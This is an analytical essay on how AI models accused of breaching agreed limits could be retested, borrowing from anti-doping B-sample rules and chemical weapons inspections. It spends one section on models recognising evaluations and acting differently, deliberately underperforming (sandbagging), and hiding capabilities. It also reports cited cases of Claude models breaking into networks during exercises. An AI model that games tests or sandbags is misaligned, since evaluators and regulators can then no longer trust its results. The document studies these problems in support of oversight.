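A developer may deny that its model ever produced an incriminating answer. Replaying the same request under the same conditions can settle this, even if the new answer does not match the original word for word. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different answers, and presents a method that allows for such differences.

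1. The developer records the prompt, the answer and the seed, a number that determines the supposedly random choices.
2. The verifier feeds the recorded answer into a trusted copy of the model and, at each word, calculates what the copy would have chosen with that seed.
3. After a mismatch the verifier continues from the recorded word, so one rounding difference does not derail the rest.
4. The verifier compares the mismatches with those that honest set-ups produce.

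More than 98 per cent of tokens matched in their tests. The method could distinguish a model from a version compressed to 4 bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Small changes in temperature were harder to detect when the two sides used different chips. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) presents a stricter check, using software that exactly reproduces, on an ordinary processor, the matrix multiplications that an Nvidia graphics chip performed. This is much slower, but a tribunal may only need to check a few disputed answers.

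A successful replay shows that the record is authentic, but not that the conclusion drawn from it is right. If an accuser tried 3,000 seeds and kept only the one that produced a break-in, the replay would work and reveal nothing about the other 2,999. Replaying nine failures a hundred times would produce the same nine failures and provide no new evidence about how often the model fails. For an agent, the replay must also include the recorded responses of its tools, so it repeats whatever was wrong with the original environment.

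Fresh trials, with new seeds chosen beforehand, test whether the first result was a fluke. But they would repeat any error in the scoring, such as a program that counts an answer as an attack whenever it contains the word "password". A different method, such as having human experts score the answers without knowing which side wants which result, could reveal such an error.

A different method can also provide much more evidence per run. In Kaur's invented example, a procedure makes a dangerous model misbehave 90 per cent of the time and an acceptable one 10 per cent of the time. A single run without misbehaviour is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean runs of a test in which a dangerous model misbehaves once in 1,000 runs and an acceptable one once in 2,000. But a procedure that makes nine models in ten misbehave whether or not they are dangerous gives no evidence about whether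 a model is dangerous, despite its high success rate.

When the facts are in dispute, the confirmatory retest therefore needs a replay if the developer denies the record, fresh trials if the allegation is about how often the model does something, and a second method if either side questions the scoring. CAS refused Patrick Sinkewitz a different test, but an AI agreement would do better to offer one, as long as the parties approve the method before anyone knows how the accused model scores on it.

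### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that the model behaves in the retest as it does elsewhere. Unlike a urine sample, a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The newest model did best within each of three companies' product lines. This measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, which is different from suspecting one unprompted or acting on that suspicion.

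A model that recognizes a test could distort the result in either direction. It might behave well because it suspects someone is watching, or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation is real. It might also hide a forbidden capability by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging.

Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they suspect a test. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that controlled simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the hazardous episodes where its written reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39 per cent of the others. This is only a correlation, and in one episode a model noted that it was probably in a test and took the dangerous step anyway. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a more direct experiment, in which Anthropic researchers suppressed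 Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to say that it was in a test. The model then became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios designed to tempt it.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), however, cites work in which editing a model's reasoning to add or remove remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on its answers. Such remarks are also an incomplete guide, since a model may recognise a test without saying so. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

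The effect need not be large to spoil a retest. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 3 per cent, and suspicion reduces it in the same proportion as in the DeepSeek figures, to about 1.8 per cent. The chance that 300 trials would confirm a breach of the 1 per cent limit would then fall from about 80 per cent to 32 per cent.

### Who should get the benefit of the doubt

When a retest confirms that a model has a prohibited capability, the developer has little reason to object that the model recognized the test. A model that breaks into a network while suspecting a test has still shown that it can break in. The objection is stronger when the red line concerns what the model tends to do, because the model might have behaved more carefully if it had believed the network was real. The developer should then have to support the objection with evidence, such as trials in which a more realistic setting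 reduced the failure rate.

A clean retest is harder to interpret. The accuser can almost always object that the model recognised the test, since most leading models can do so. If that objection were enough by itself, no retest could clear the accused and holding one would be pointless. As with a claim that a B sample has degraded, the accuser should have to show that the suspected distortion probably happened.

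Testers could get such evidence by comparing the model's behaviour in obvious and well-disguised tests, or by suppressing its recognition of tests, as Anthropic did. To check for a hidden capability, they could give the model some further training on the task and see whether its performance improves far more than the training could explain. If these checks find nothing, doubt about whether the model recognised the tests should not be enough to punish a developer.

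For temporary safety measures, a clean retest does not have to count as an acquittal. A regulator deciding whether to keep a possibly dangerous model offline for another month can reasonably lean towards caution. An innocent developer would face a delay, which the agreement could limit or compensate.

The developer's conduct should also count, because the developer trains the model and can influence what it learns about tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses OpenAI's training against covert misbehaviour, which reduced the misbehaviour testers saw but also made the models more aware of their situation. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising tests. The agreement should punish a developer that trains its model to recognise the official retest, whatever the retest shows, because that is tampering with the specimen. A developer that accidentally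 teaches its model to recognise tests while trying to make it safer has done nothing wrong.

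## Who would run the AI retest and what the accused could observe

No AI testing organisation yet has the standing of a WADA-accredited laboratory. The most likely candidates to run the retest are the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up since 2023, and independent organisations such as METR. Some of the institutes have tested the same models together, which gives a rough idea of how closely competent testers agree.

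### Three joint exercises

The institutes belong to an international network. It ran joint exercises in November 2024, February 2025 and mid-2025, and China did not take part in any of them. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says the exercises aim to refine how members test advanced systems.

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each ran the same public tests on Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta released openly. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the results for school maths problems and a reading test in which some questions have no answer.

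| Institute | Maths score | Reading score | Instructions for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning |
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Basic, with four worked examples |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 | Basic, with no examples |

The gap in maths was a mistake. The three teams exchanged code, read transcripts together, and found that they had set different limits on answer length and used different programs to extract the final number. The gap in reading came from different instructions, which the teams had chosen on purpose to see how much the instructions mattered.

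If an agreement had banned any model that scored above 80 on the reading test, the American institute would have reported a breach and the other two would have cleared the model. The American and British institutes gave margins of error of 0.3 and 0.4 points. These margins account for chance but not for the choice of instructions, which changed the score by more than nine points.

The second exercise looked at how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

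The third joint testing exercise dealt with AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists nine participants: the European Commission and public bodies from Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. It identifies the models only by letters, so an outside laboratory could not repeat the work.

One half of the exercise tested whether two agents would commit fraud or leak private information, using 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Singapore ran the main tests and the members scored the transcripts. On average the human scorers passed the larger model on about 46 per cent of tasks and the smaller one on about 23 per cent. Two other AI models also scored the transcripts, and their scores differed from the humans' on 15 to 41 per cent of them, depending on the scoring model and the language.

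The AI scorers were usually more lenient than the human scorers. Some agents started on a harmful request and then stopped to ask a question. The human scorers failed these agents for partly complying, while the AI scorers sometimes passed them because they had not finished. The human scorers also disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent may send a doctor someone's personal data without removing the name.

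A limit of 1 per cent on misbehaviour would be unenforceable if scorers disagreed about 15 per cent of the transcripts. A break-in at a named network should be easier to recognise than a careless email, but the agreement would still have to say whether an unfinished attempt counts.

The other half consisted of hacking exercises. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran them (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025), along with the British and Australian institutes. They gave two models ten attempts at each task. In a set of 79 tasks, one model solved 45 on only some of its attempts, and the other solved 39 on only some. Raising the temperature made one model perform worse but did not affect the other. Removing a tool or rewording the instructions made no significant difference to either.

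The members mostly divided the work in this exercise, so it does not show how often they would reach the same verdict working separately. The 2024 exercise is better evidence on that, but it was about school maths.

### Accrediting the testers

No public body appears to have accredited testers of advanced AI models in the way WADA accredits laboratories. Bodies that certify companies' AI management systems can be accredited, and a 2025 international standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for them. But they check whether a company has proper procedures, not whether its model can break into a network.

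ISO/IEC 17025, the standard used to accredit anti-doping laboratories, covers testing of all kinds and could in principle extend to AI. But laboratories are accredited for particular methods, and many red lines have no agreed method. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Her objection is weaker for some capabilities. It is fairly clear whether a model got into a locked test server, so accreditation could start with tests of that kind.

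A blind test of the testers might go as follows.

1. The accrediting body trains a batch of models. Some have a planted fault, such as attacking a neighbouring network in 3 per cent of runs, and the rest do not.
2. It sends them to the tester under code numbers, mixed in with ordinary work if it can.
3. The tester reports which models cross the red line, and how often.
4. The body compares the report with what it planted, and counts false accusations separately from missed faults.

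To be 95 per cent confident that a tester wrongly accuses fewer than one clean model in 20, the body would need to see the tester clear 59 clean models in a row, since 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. Preparing that many models is a lot of work, but the body could reduce it by making many of them from one model with small amounts of extra training, and by sending the same batch to every tester.

A chemist who adds nothing to clean urine can be confident that it contains no steroid, but a model with no planted fault may still have one that nobody has noticed. Planted faults may also be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training. The accrediting body could partly make up for these problems by including a model that experts have already studied for months and checking how much of its known ability a tester can draw out in a week. The reading scores suggest that national institutes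 would differ a good deal on such a test. To check the scorers, the body could mix in transcripts with agreed scores.

The retester's independence could be harder to establish than its skill. WADA does not let sports bodies run its laboratories. Under the same rule, a government's institute could not run the retest when that government is the accuser or the accused, and most institutes able to do this work belong to governments. Private testers avoid that conflict but usually need the developer's permission for any access.

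### One laboratory or two

In doping cases the laboratory that tested the A sample normally tests the B sample too. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 uses a different procedure, set out in paragraphs 52 to 58 of Part II of its Verification Annex.

- Representatives of the inspected state or facility take the samples, at the inspectors' request and in their presence. The inspectors may take samples themselves if both sides agree in advance.
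- Where possible, the analysis happens on site. The inspected state may keep portions of all samples, or take duplicates, and may be present for this analysis.
- If the inspectors send samples away, at least two designated laboratories must analyse them. The head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) certifies the laboratories and chooses which to use.
- The organisation's staff report the results, with details of the equipment and methods.

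Unlike an athlete, an inspected state has no right under these paragraphs to watch the work at the designated laboratories. In exchange, a second laboratory also tests the sample, and the state gets a portion to test itself.

For a dispute between states, the chemical weapons rule seems clearly better. A state accused by a rival has little reason to trust a laboratory to recheck its own work, particularly one in an unfriendly country. Two laboratories with separate staff and machines are unlikely to make the same mistake, and the parties could exclude their own institutes from the choice. Each laboratory and the accused can have a complete copy of the model, so the specimen does not need to be divided.

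Requiring both laboratories to find a breach would let more guilty models through. In the earlier example, a model that misbehaved in 3 per cent of runs had about an 80 per cent chance of exceeding a 1 per cent limit in a test of 300 runs. Its chance of exceeding the limit at both laboratories is about 64 per cent. Doubling the runs at each laboratory to 600 would more than make up for this, raising the chance to about 94 per cent.

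A second laboratory is also another place where someone could steal the model. One good laboratory and an outside expert to check the scoring might be enough for a dispute between a company and its national regulator, where both accept the same courts.

These paragraphs of the Annex do not cover disagreement between the two laboratories. An AI agreement would have to, because the 2024 exercise suggests that disagreement would be common. Exchanging code and transcripts worked well in that exercise. But testers who look for mistakes only when their result differs from the rest will tend to end up agreeing, whoever was right at the start. The laboratories should therefore submit sealed results before they see each other's, and the tribunal should keep the originals alongside any corrections. If the laboratories find no mistake and still disagree, the breach is unproven.

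Even a good procedure may not persuade a hostile state. In April 2018, after designated laboratories had confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent used in Salisbury, Russia's foreign minister said that a Swiss laboratory had found a different chemical, BZ. The OPCW answered that a precursor of BZ had been in a control sample it had prepared to check the laboratories' work. If testers use control models in a real AI dispute, they should give the tribunal a sealed list of them beforehand, so that nobody can later misrepresent which faults were planted.

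### What a developer could watch

An athlete's expert can see a technician pick up the wrong bottle, but a developer's engineer would see almost nothing by standing next to the computers. For the developer, being present therefore has to mean having access to particular checks and records. As with athletes, the reasons for allowing this are that the accused may notice mistakes and is arguably owed the chance to look for them.

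| What the developer may do | Mistakes this could expose | Mistakes it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the hashes of the copy | Testers have loaded an old or altered version | A faulty test environment |
| Watch the set-up | An open internet connection, a missing filter, too short a limit on answers | Bad scoring |
| Read every transcript | A scoring program that misreads answers, a tester who gives hints | Missing or invented transcripts |
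| Propose settings | Conditions unlike those in the agreement | Faults that affect every setting |
| Run its own copy in parallel | Faulty machines, invented results | Faults in the shared questions or scoring |

A developer that finds that a hash doesn't match should be able to stop the retest, as an athlete can when the seal on a sample is broken. For other complaints, the retest should normally continue with the objection on record, because a developer that could stop it over any detail could always avoid being retested.

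Watching the set-up might have prevented the break-ins by Claude models, which all happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. An engineer who tried to reach an outside website before an exercise started would have found the open internet connection.

The developer needs the full set of transcripts and enough time to examine them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the company first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts with AI agents. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, which Anthropic found only while gathering material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, of which a first pass flagged 9.2 million for closer review by Claude. The wider scan found no other case as serious. Nobody could read that many transcripts during a laboratory visit, so a developer would need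 permission to use its own search software. The laboratory could commit to the full set by publishing a hash of it before anyone knows the score.

A developer might propose settings with standing instructions that look harmless but contain a phrase its model has learned to associate with tests. Developers should therefore submit proposals in writing before the retest, and the testers should run them as extra trials and score them separately. For example, if a filter blocks every attack, the testers should record that result, but they should still test the model without the filter if the agreement forbids the capability itself.

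Running a copy in parallel most closely resembles the portion of a sample that a state keeps under the chemical weapons rules. It gives the developer the strongest check on the laboratory, since both can use the same seeds and compare answers line by line. It also requires the laboratory to give the developer its questions.

### Weights on one side, questions on the other

The developer wants to keep its weights from the tester because anyone who copies them has the whole product, including any forbidden capability. The tester wants to keep its questions from the developer, partly because some are dangerous. The answer key to a test of knowledge about making a pathogen, for example, would be a partial recipe. Other questions are harmless but lose their value for future tests once a developer can train a model on them.

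Secure hardware can hide both, as it does in the audit that Schnabl and colleagues designed, which releases only an overall score. That works for a routine check, but it deprives the accused of the transcripts. In the same team's experiment, the compressed Llama model scored 51.4 per cent on general knowledge, or 57.4 per cent when the answers that the scoring program could not read were left out. About one answer in ten must therefore have been unreadable, and a developer who received only the final score could not have known this.

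The protected software could also save the transcripts in encrypted form and publish their hash. If the developer challenged the result, a scientist appointed by the tribunal could open a random sample of the transcripts, or all of them.

Imamura's design keeps only the developer's material secret and lets outsiders inspect even the prompts for an AI auditor. An accused developer would much prefer this design, but it rules out secret questions.

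When the accused is a state, it may be able to defeat the hardware's security. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that existing AI chips might not be secure enough against well-resourced governments. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a stronger design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks what the chip does and signs claims about it. Any attempt to open the enclosure would wipe the secret keys. The design would be open source so that rival states could examine it, and they would also have to monitor the supply chain. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues expect early versions to compromise on security. They also say that better hardware would not solve one of the hardest problems, which is that models can be trained to underperform on tests.

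Guards and locked doors may give a retest the security that chips cannot yet provide. Scher and Thiergart call a data centre that both sides trust "a tall order" for checking large amounts of a country's computing. A retest needs much less computing. A two-terabyte model, like the one in the earlier example, fits with some room to spare in the memory of four ordinary AI servers, which together hold 32 chips of 80 gigabytes each. Two governments could put the servers in a room in a third country with no network connection, inspect them together, post their own guards and destroy the storage afterwards. A hidden flaw in the servers would still worry them, but without a network it would be much harder to use it to get the weights out.

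The older solution is to use cleared experts. Courts in commercial disputes sometimes let outside lawyers and specialists read a rival's secrets on condition that they do not share them with their own client. A developer could choose an expert to see the questions and transcripts on the same terms. But the expert would have trouble interpreting an odd transcript, because they could not discuss it with the developer's engineers, who would be best able to explain it.

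Two states would also have to agree on who clears the experts, since neither will rely on the other's security service. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a workable procedure for its inspectors, in which each state receives a list of names and has 30 days after acknowledging it to reject any of them in writing. An AI agreement could keep a similar list of experts and settle objections before any case arose.

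The third possibility is to disclose the questions after the copy is sealed. The developer can no longer change the copy, so the tester can show the developer every question without compromising the present case. This holds only if the seal covers the filters and instructions as well as the weights, and if the retest runs on machines the developer does not control. Otherwise the developer could recognise the questions as they arrived and alter the answers.

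Disclosing test questions can make later tests understate a model's failure rate. Suppose the tester has a bank of 3,000 questions, draws 300 at random for each dispute and then discloses them. A developer trains its next model to behave well on every disclosed question and changes nothing else. If the new model's true failure rate is 3 per cent, a test drawn from the whole bank will measure about 2.7 per cent after one dispute and, if no question is drawn twice, 1.5 per cent after five. The tester can avoid this by replacing disclosed questions with new ones, which takes little work for arithmetic problems but a lot for realistic computer networks.

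If test questions are kept secret only so that they can be reused, the normal rule should probably be to disclose them to the accused once the model is sealed. The accused then sees the evidence and the accuser pays for new questions, which seems fair. Questions that contain dangerous information, such as a recipe for a pathogen, are unsafe to hand over even after the model is sealed. For those, the best the accused can get is probably a review by a cleared expert.

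### What METR could tell its readers

Developers have begun to let outsiders check secret evidence on terms the two sides negotiate. METR's reviews of Anthropic show how those terms affect people who did not take part in the review.

In an early review, METR (2026) examined a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR five passages that were missing from the public version, and METR judged the redactions against four criteria. Readers could therefore learn whether an outsider thought the redactions were reasonable, but not what the passages contained.

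The next review concerned Anthropic's *Risk Report*, issued in August 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review and did neither. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report can learn from the review that the report made the monitoring look too strong, but they cannot examine the omitted examples to judge how serious the error is.

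For a third piece of work, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, METR had much wider access but could publish less of what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. The assessment also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might therefore have read it differently, and the public cannot tell without seeing it.

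That uncertainty matters because some of the conclusions were uncomfortable for Anthropic. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day, that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

These were voluntary reviews, and Anthropic might have shared less without the right to redact. The same terms would not work in a breach case, because either the accused developer or the accuser could use a veto over the tester's report to suppress an unfavorable result. METR's right to disclose that something is missing, and whether the conclusion depends on it, is worth copying. In a breach case, the tribunal and a representative of the accused would also have to see the missing material, because a public note about redactions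 would only show them where to look.

### What EU law already gives a developer

The closest legal procedure to this is in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose AI model if the developer's documents do not show whether it complies with the Act, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole Union. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an online interface or other technical means. Its request must state the legal basis, the reasons and the deadline.

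Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers under Article 101 up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access for an evaluation is punishable in its own right, much as refusing a doping test is. But the Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, whereas liability in anti-doping is strict. An accurate test result would therefore not settle the case by itself.

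Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. The authority must state the exact grounds for a decision and explain how to challenge it. It must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond before it decides, but in an emergency it can act first and hear the developer afterwards. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must also send the developer its preliminary findings. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

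None of these articles mentions a sealed copy, a second test or a right to watch the first. Articles 92 and 101 leave the details to implementing rules, including how the Commission chooses its experts and what safeguards apply before it imposes a fine. Unless those rules grant access to the transcripts, a developer disputing an evaluation would have to argue that its right to be heard means little if it cannot see how the testers reached their result.

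## A confirmatory retest of an accused AI model, worked through

This case is invented. Several countries agree that AI models must not help with attacks on hospital computer systems, and that a deployed model may comply with at most 1 per cent of such requests. A testing institute in one country sends 300 requests to a company's model in another, and the model complies with nine. The lower bound on its failure rate is about 1.6 per cent, so the institute (the accuser) reports a breach. The company (the developer) denies it.

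Suppose the countries have set up the necessary institutions. Developers deposit every deployed system with an escrow holder and log its hashes publicly, and each answer carries a signed attestation. A separate body in a neutral country runs retests, and a tribunal hears disputes. A retest confirms a breach only if its own lower bound is above 1 per cent.

### From notice to report

The accuser notifies the developer on day 0. Under WADA's 2027 results management standard, the anti-doping organisation tells the athlete about the finding, the possible penalties, and the rights to request a B test, attend it and ask for records. The accuser can cover the same points in its notice. The athlete sealed the B bottle weeks before any notice, but a developer can alter a live service in minutes, so the accuser should have the escrow holder lock the deposit before it sends the notice. If the developer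 does not request a retest within five days, it loses the right to one, just as an athlete may lose the right to a B test.

The escrow holder then makes two matching copies, one for the retester and one for the developer. This adapts the 2027 testing standard's rule on dividing a specimen between the A and B bottles, except that each side gets the whole system that the developer sealed on the day of deployment, including the safety filter and standing instructions.

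On day 2 both sides compute the hashes separately and sign the results. Under the World Anti-Doping Agency's *2027 International Standard for Laboratories* (2026), the athlete or a witness signs to confirm the seal and the code, and the test stops if they refuse because either is wrong. An AI system has many parts to check instead of a single code. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a signed public manifest that was designed for a different purpose but would suit this check. It has separate hashes for the model, the prompt template, the scoring rubric and the software that runs them. The developer would add its filter to the manifest. The two sides compare the copies with this manifest and with the attestations on the answers from the first test.

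The accuser hands over its records by day 4. They include all 300 transcripts, the settings, the scores and a count of every run the accuser made, reported or not. A cleared expert reads any material that is too dangerous to hand over. In anti-doping, an athlete has to request the laboratory's documents, which should arrive within 15 days, and the B test can go ahead without them. The AI rule requires the records before the retest so that the developer can find a mistake before the retester repeats it.

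The retester proposes day 8 for the retest and offers days 10 and 14 if the developer's expert is busy. This follows the sporting rule on alternative dates, with an independent witness as a last resort. The timetable can be shorter than in sport because nobody has to travel with a specimen or book a chemist. The witness needs more skill than in sport, enough to read the set-up files and notice that the filter is off.

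Only the new measurement counts in the retest, as in the B test for natural hormones. The retester draws 300 new requests from the same secret bank. Each side submits a sealed random number beforehand, and the two numbers together determine the requests and the seeds, so neither side can steer the draw. The scorers do not know the running total.

The retest can't use two of the sporting rules. WADA normally keeps the B test in the laboratory that tested the A sample, but a retest between countries needs a different tester. WADA also lets a laboratory repeat an inconclusive B test and discard the earlier result, which would let a tester repeat the model's test until seven failures turned up. The retester may therefore start again only for faults listed in advance, such as a power cut, and must decide to do so before anyone scores the answers.

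The report follows within three days, by day 17 at the latest. For most drugs, a laboratory's B report only has to name the substance, but the retester's report has to give the number of failures, both bounds, the transcript of each failure and any objections from the developer's expert. The report also has to allow a third result, "undecided", besides "above the limit" and "below the limit".

### Seven failures in 300

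Suppose the model complies with seven of the new requests. The lower bound is then about 1.1 per cent, and the retest confirms the breach even though the number of failures fell from nine to seven.

But with six failures instead of seven, the lower bound would be 0.9 per cent and the result undecided, so the developer's expert will look for the weakest of the seven. In one, the model may have given instructions that were years out of date and would not have worked. If the scoring rubric covers useless help, the tribunal applies it. Otherwise the answer should probably not count as a failure, because the accuser has to prove the breach. The accuser can likewise ask the tribunal to review answers that the scorers treated as refusals.

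Such arguments would be common, given how often scorers disagreed in the safety institutes' third joint exercise. A close case could easily depend more on the rubric than on the statistics, which is a good reason to include the rubric's hash in the manifest.

### Five failures in 300

With five failures, the lower bound is about 0.7 per cent, so the retest does not confirm the breach. It does not clear the developer either, because the observed rate of 1.7 per cent is still over the limit and the upper bound is about 3.5 per cent. A model with a true rate of 2 per cent is about 1.6 times as likely to produce exactly five failures as one with a true rate of 1 per cent.

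An athlete whose B sample is negative no longer faces the charge that a banned substance was present, and the developer should likewise face no penalty. But the accuser should not have to say that the model is safe, and the developer should not advertise the result as an acquittal.

A retest of 300 trials is a poor way to clear a model, because only a perfect score brings the upper bound on its failure rate below 1 per cent. A model that fails half as often as the agreement allows has about a 22 per cent chance of a perfect score. The developer might want a longer test, and the agreement could offer one further round of 3,000 trials, judged on its own. In that round, 20 or fewer failures would bring the upper bound below the limit, and a model that fails at half the limit would have about a 92 per cent chance of passing.

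The further round also gives the accuser another chance to prove a breach. If 40 failures were enough, the total risk of condemning a model exactly at the limit would rise from about 3 per cent to between 7 and 8 per cent. Requiring 43 failures would lower that risk to under 5 per cent, and a model with a true rate of 2 per cent would still be caught in this round about 99 times in 100. If there were 21 to 42 failures, the case would end as unproven.

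### The hashes do not match

Now suppose the hash checks on day 2 show that the sealed copy differs from the system that answered the first 300 requests. The retest must stop because its findings would be about a different system, just as a B test stops when the code on the bottle is wrong.

A mismatch is weak evidence of cheating. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that companies routinely change the weights, instructions, filters and software behind a model without changing its name. They analysed 69,600 observations of an identifying code that OpenAI attaches to its answers, covering six model names over two months. None of the services, including dated versions that are supposed to stay fixed, was stable enough for the code to identify the system behind it. They also discuss the reports in December 2025 that xAI's Grok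 could generate sexualised images of minors. Regulators in several places acted, but it remains unclear which version produced the images.

The tribunal must therefore find out which part differs and who was responsible. If only the serving software has changed, the two sides might agree to go ahead with the retest. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a secure record of every change could show whether one model is a version of another with only a few alterations. Such a record would help the tribunal judge a larger difference, though even a small alteration to the instructions can change how a model behaves.

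If the escrow holder supplied the wrong copy, it should supply the right one and the timetable should restart. If the developer updated its service without depositing the new version, it has broken a separate duty and should lose the retest. This has a precedent in the Code, under which an athlete who waives the B test can be found guilty on the A sample alone. The developer could still use the accuser's records to argue that the first test was wrong. If nobody can recover the right system and the developer is not to blame, the accusation should fail.

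### The first test left out the safety filter

In the fourth version, the developer reads the accuser's records and finds that the 300 requests went through a connection meant for researchers, which bypassed the filter. The agreement limits what a deployed model may do, and customers get the filter, so this is a departure from the test rules. (If the agreement had banned the capability itself, leaving out the filter would have been correct.)

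Suppose the tribunal applies a burden shift modelled on Article 3.2.2 of the 2027 Code. The tribunal begins by presuming that the accuser tested properly. The developer has to prove the omission on the balance of probability, which it can do from the records. It must then show that the omission could reasonably have caused the finding. To do this, it only needs to run the preserved filter on the nine answers that counted as failures, because the filter cannot turn any of the other 291 answers into a failure.

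| Failures the filter would have blocked | Failures left in 300 | Lower bound | Does the burden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1.3 per cent | No |
| 2 | 7 | 1.1 per cent | No |
| 3 | 6 | 0.9 per cent | Yes |
| 5 | 4 | 0.5 per cent | Yes |

If the filter would have blocked three or more, the accuser has to prove to the tribunal's comfortable satisfaction that omitting it did not cause the finding. The easiest way is to retest the complete system, because seven failures with the filter on would prove the breach regardless of what went wrong in the first test. Without a retest, the accuser would have little evidence to rebut the recount, and the finding should be set aside.

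No AI tester has yet earned the presumption this argument starts from, because none has a record of inspections and blind tests like that of WADA's laboratories. Even competent testers make set-up mistakes of this kind, as the open internet connection in the Claude exercises showed. The accuser here also ran the test, so its independence is in doubt as well as its skill.

The presumption of proper testing matters most when the records are unclear. If they don't show whether the filter was on, a tribunal will side with the accuser if it presumes proper testing and with the developer otherwise. Siding with the developer seems fairer, since the accuser could have settled the question by saving one signed attestation. For now, the accuser should have to prove that it tested the complete system. A retester that passes enough blind tests on models with and without planted faults could later be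 presumed to have done that kind of test properly.

### When the tester shuts the developer out

Suppose instead that the retester finds seven failures, but sent notice of the test date to the wrong address and ran the test without the developer's expert. The tribunal would discard the result under the approach CAS took in Tong Wen's case. Under the 2027 Code and its comment on "fundamental" breaches, the result would stand unless the developer's absence could reasonably have affected it.

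Under the 2027 rule, the result would usually stand. The developer can recompute the hashes, read every transcript and run its own copy of the model with the same seeds. If all of that agrees with the report, the developer would struggle to name anything its expert might have caught. But, as in sport, a tester confident of its work would have little reason to invite anyone.

Discarding the result does much less harm here than in sport, because the retest can be repeated. A developer can check a hash just as well a second time, whereas Tong could not inspect the seal once it had been broken. The retester can also run another 300 trials within days. So the better rule for AI is to discard the result and repeat the retest, at the tester's expense, if the developer asks promptly. The 2027 rule could apply when a repeat is impossible, for instance because the last copy has been lost.

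Only the developer should be able to request a repeat. Otherwise an accuser disappointed by two failures in 300 could use the expert's absence to demand another retest. The rule still helps some guilty developers, because a model over the limit is less likely to fail two retests than one. The agreement could reduce this advantage by requiring 600 trials in the repeat.

### Leaving a dangerous model in use

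The first objection is that people can keep misusing the model for the 17 days before the report arrives. If they send it 1,000 forbidden requests a day and it complies with 3 per cent, it will help with 510 of them in that time. A model exactly at the limit would help with 170.

Sport deals with the same problem by suspending athletes before the B test. Article 7.4.1 of the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA)'s 2027 Code requires suspension for drugs such as anabolic steroids as soon as the organisation sends the notice. Suspension is optional for drugs that an athlete is more likely to have taken for a reason other than improving performance. One way an athlete can get a mandatory suspension lifted is by showing that a panel is "likely" to find no violation. WADA defines "likely" as somewhat less than the balance of probability but substantially more than a mere possibility. A single CAS arbitrator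 hears any appeal while the main case continues.

An AI agreement could copy most of this. For example, the developer that found the missing filter could get a suspension lifted before the retest if the filter would have blocked five of the nine answers. A regulator can also suspend only part of a service, by having the developer block requests about hospital systems and leave the rest running. Sport lacks this option because an athlete either competes or does not. A partial suspension would usually be enough here, and a mistaken accusation would then do far less damage.

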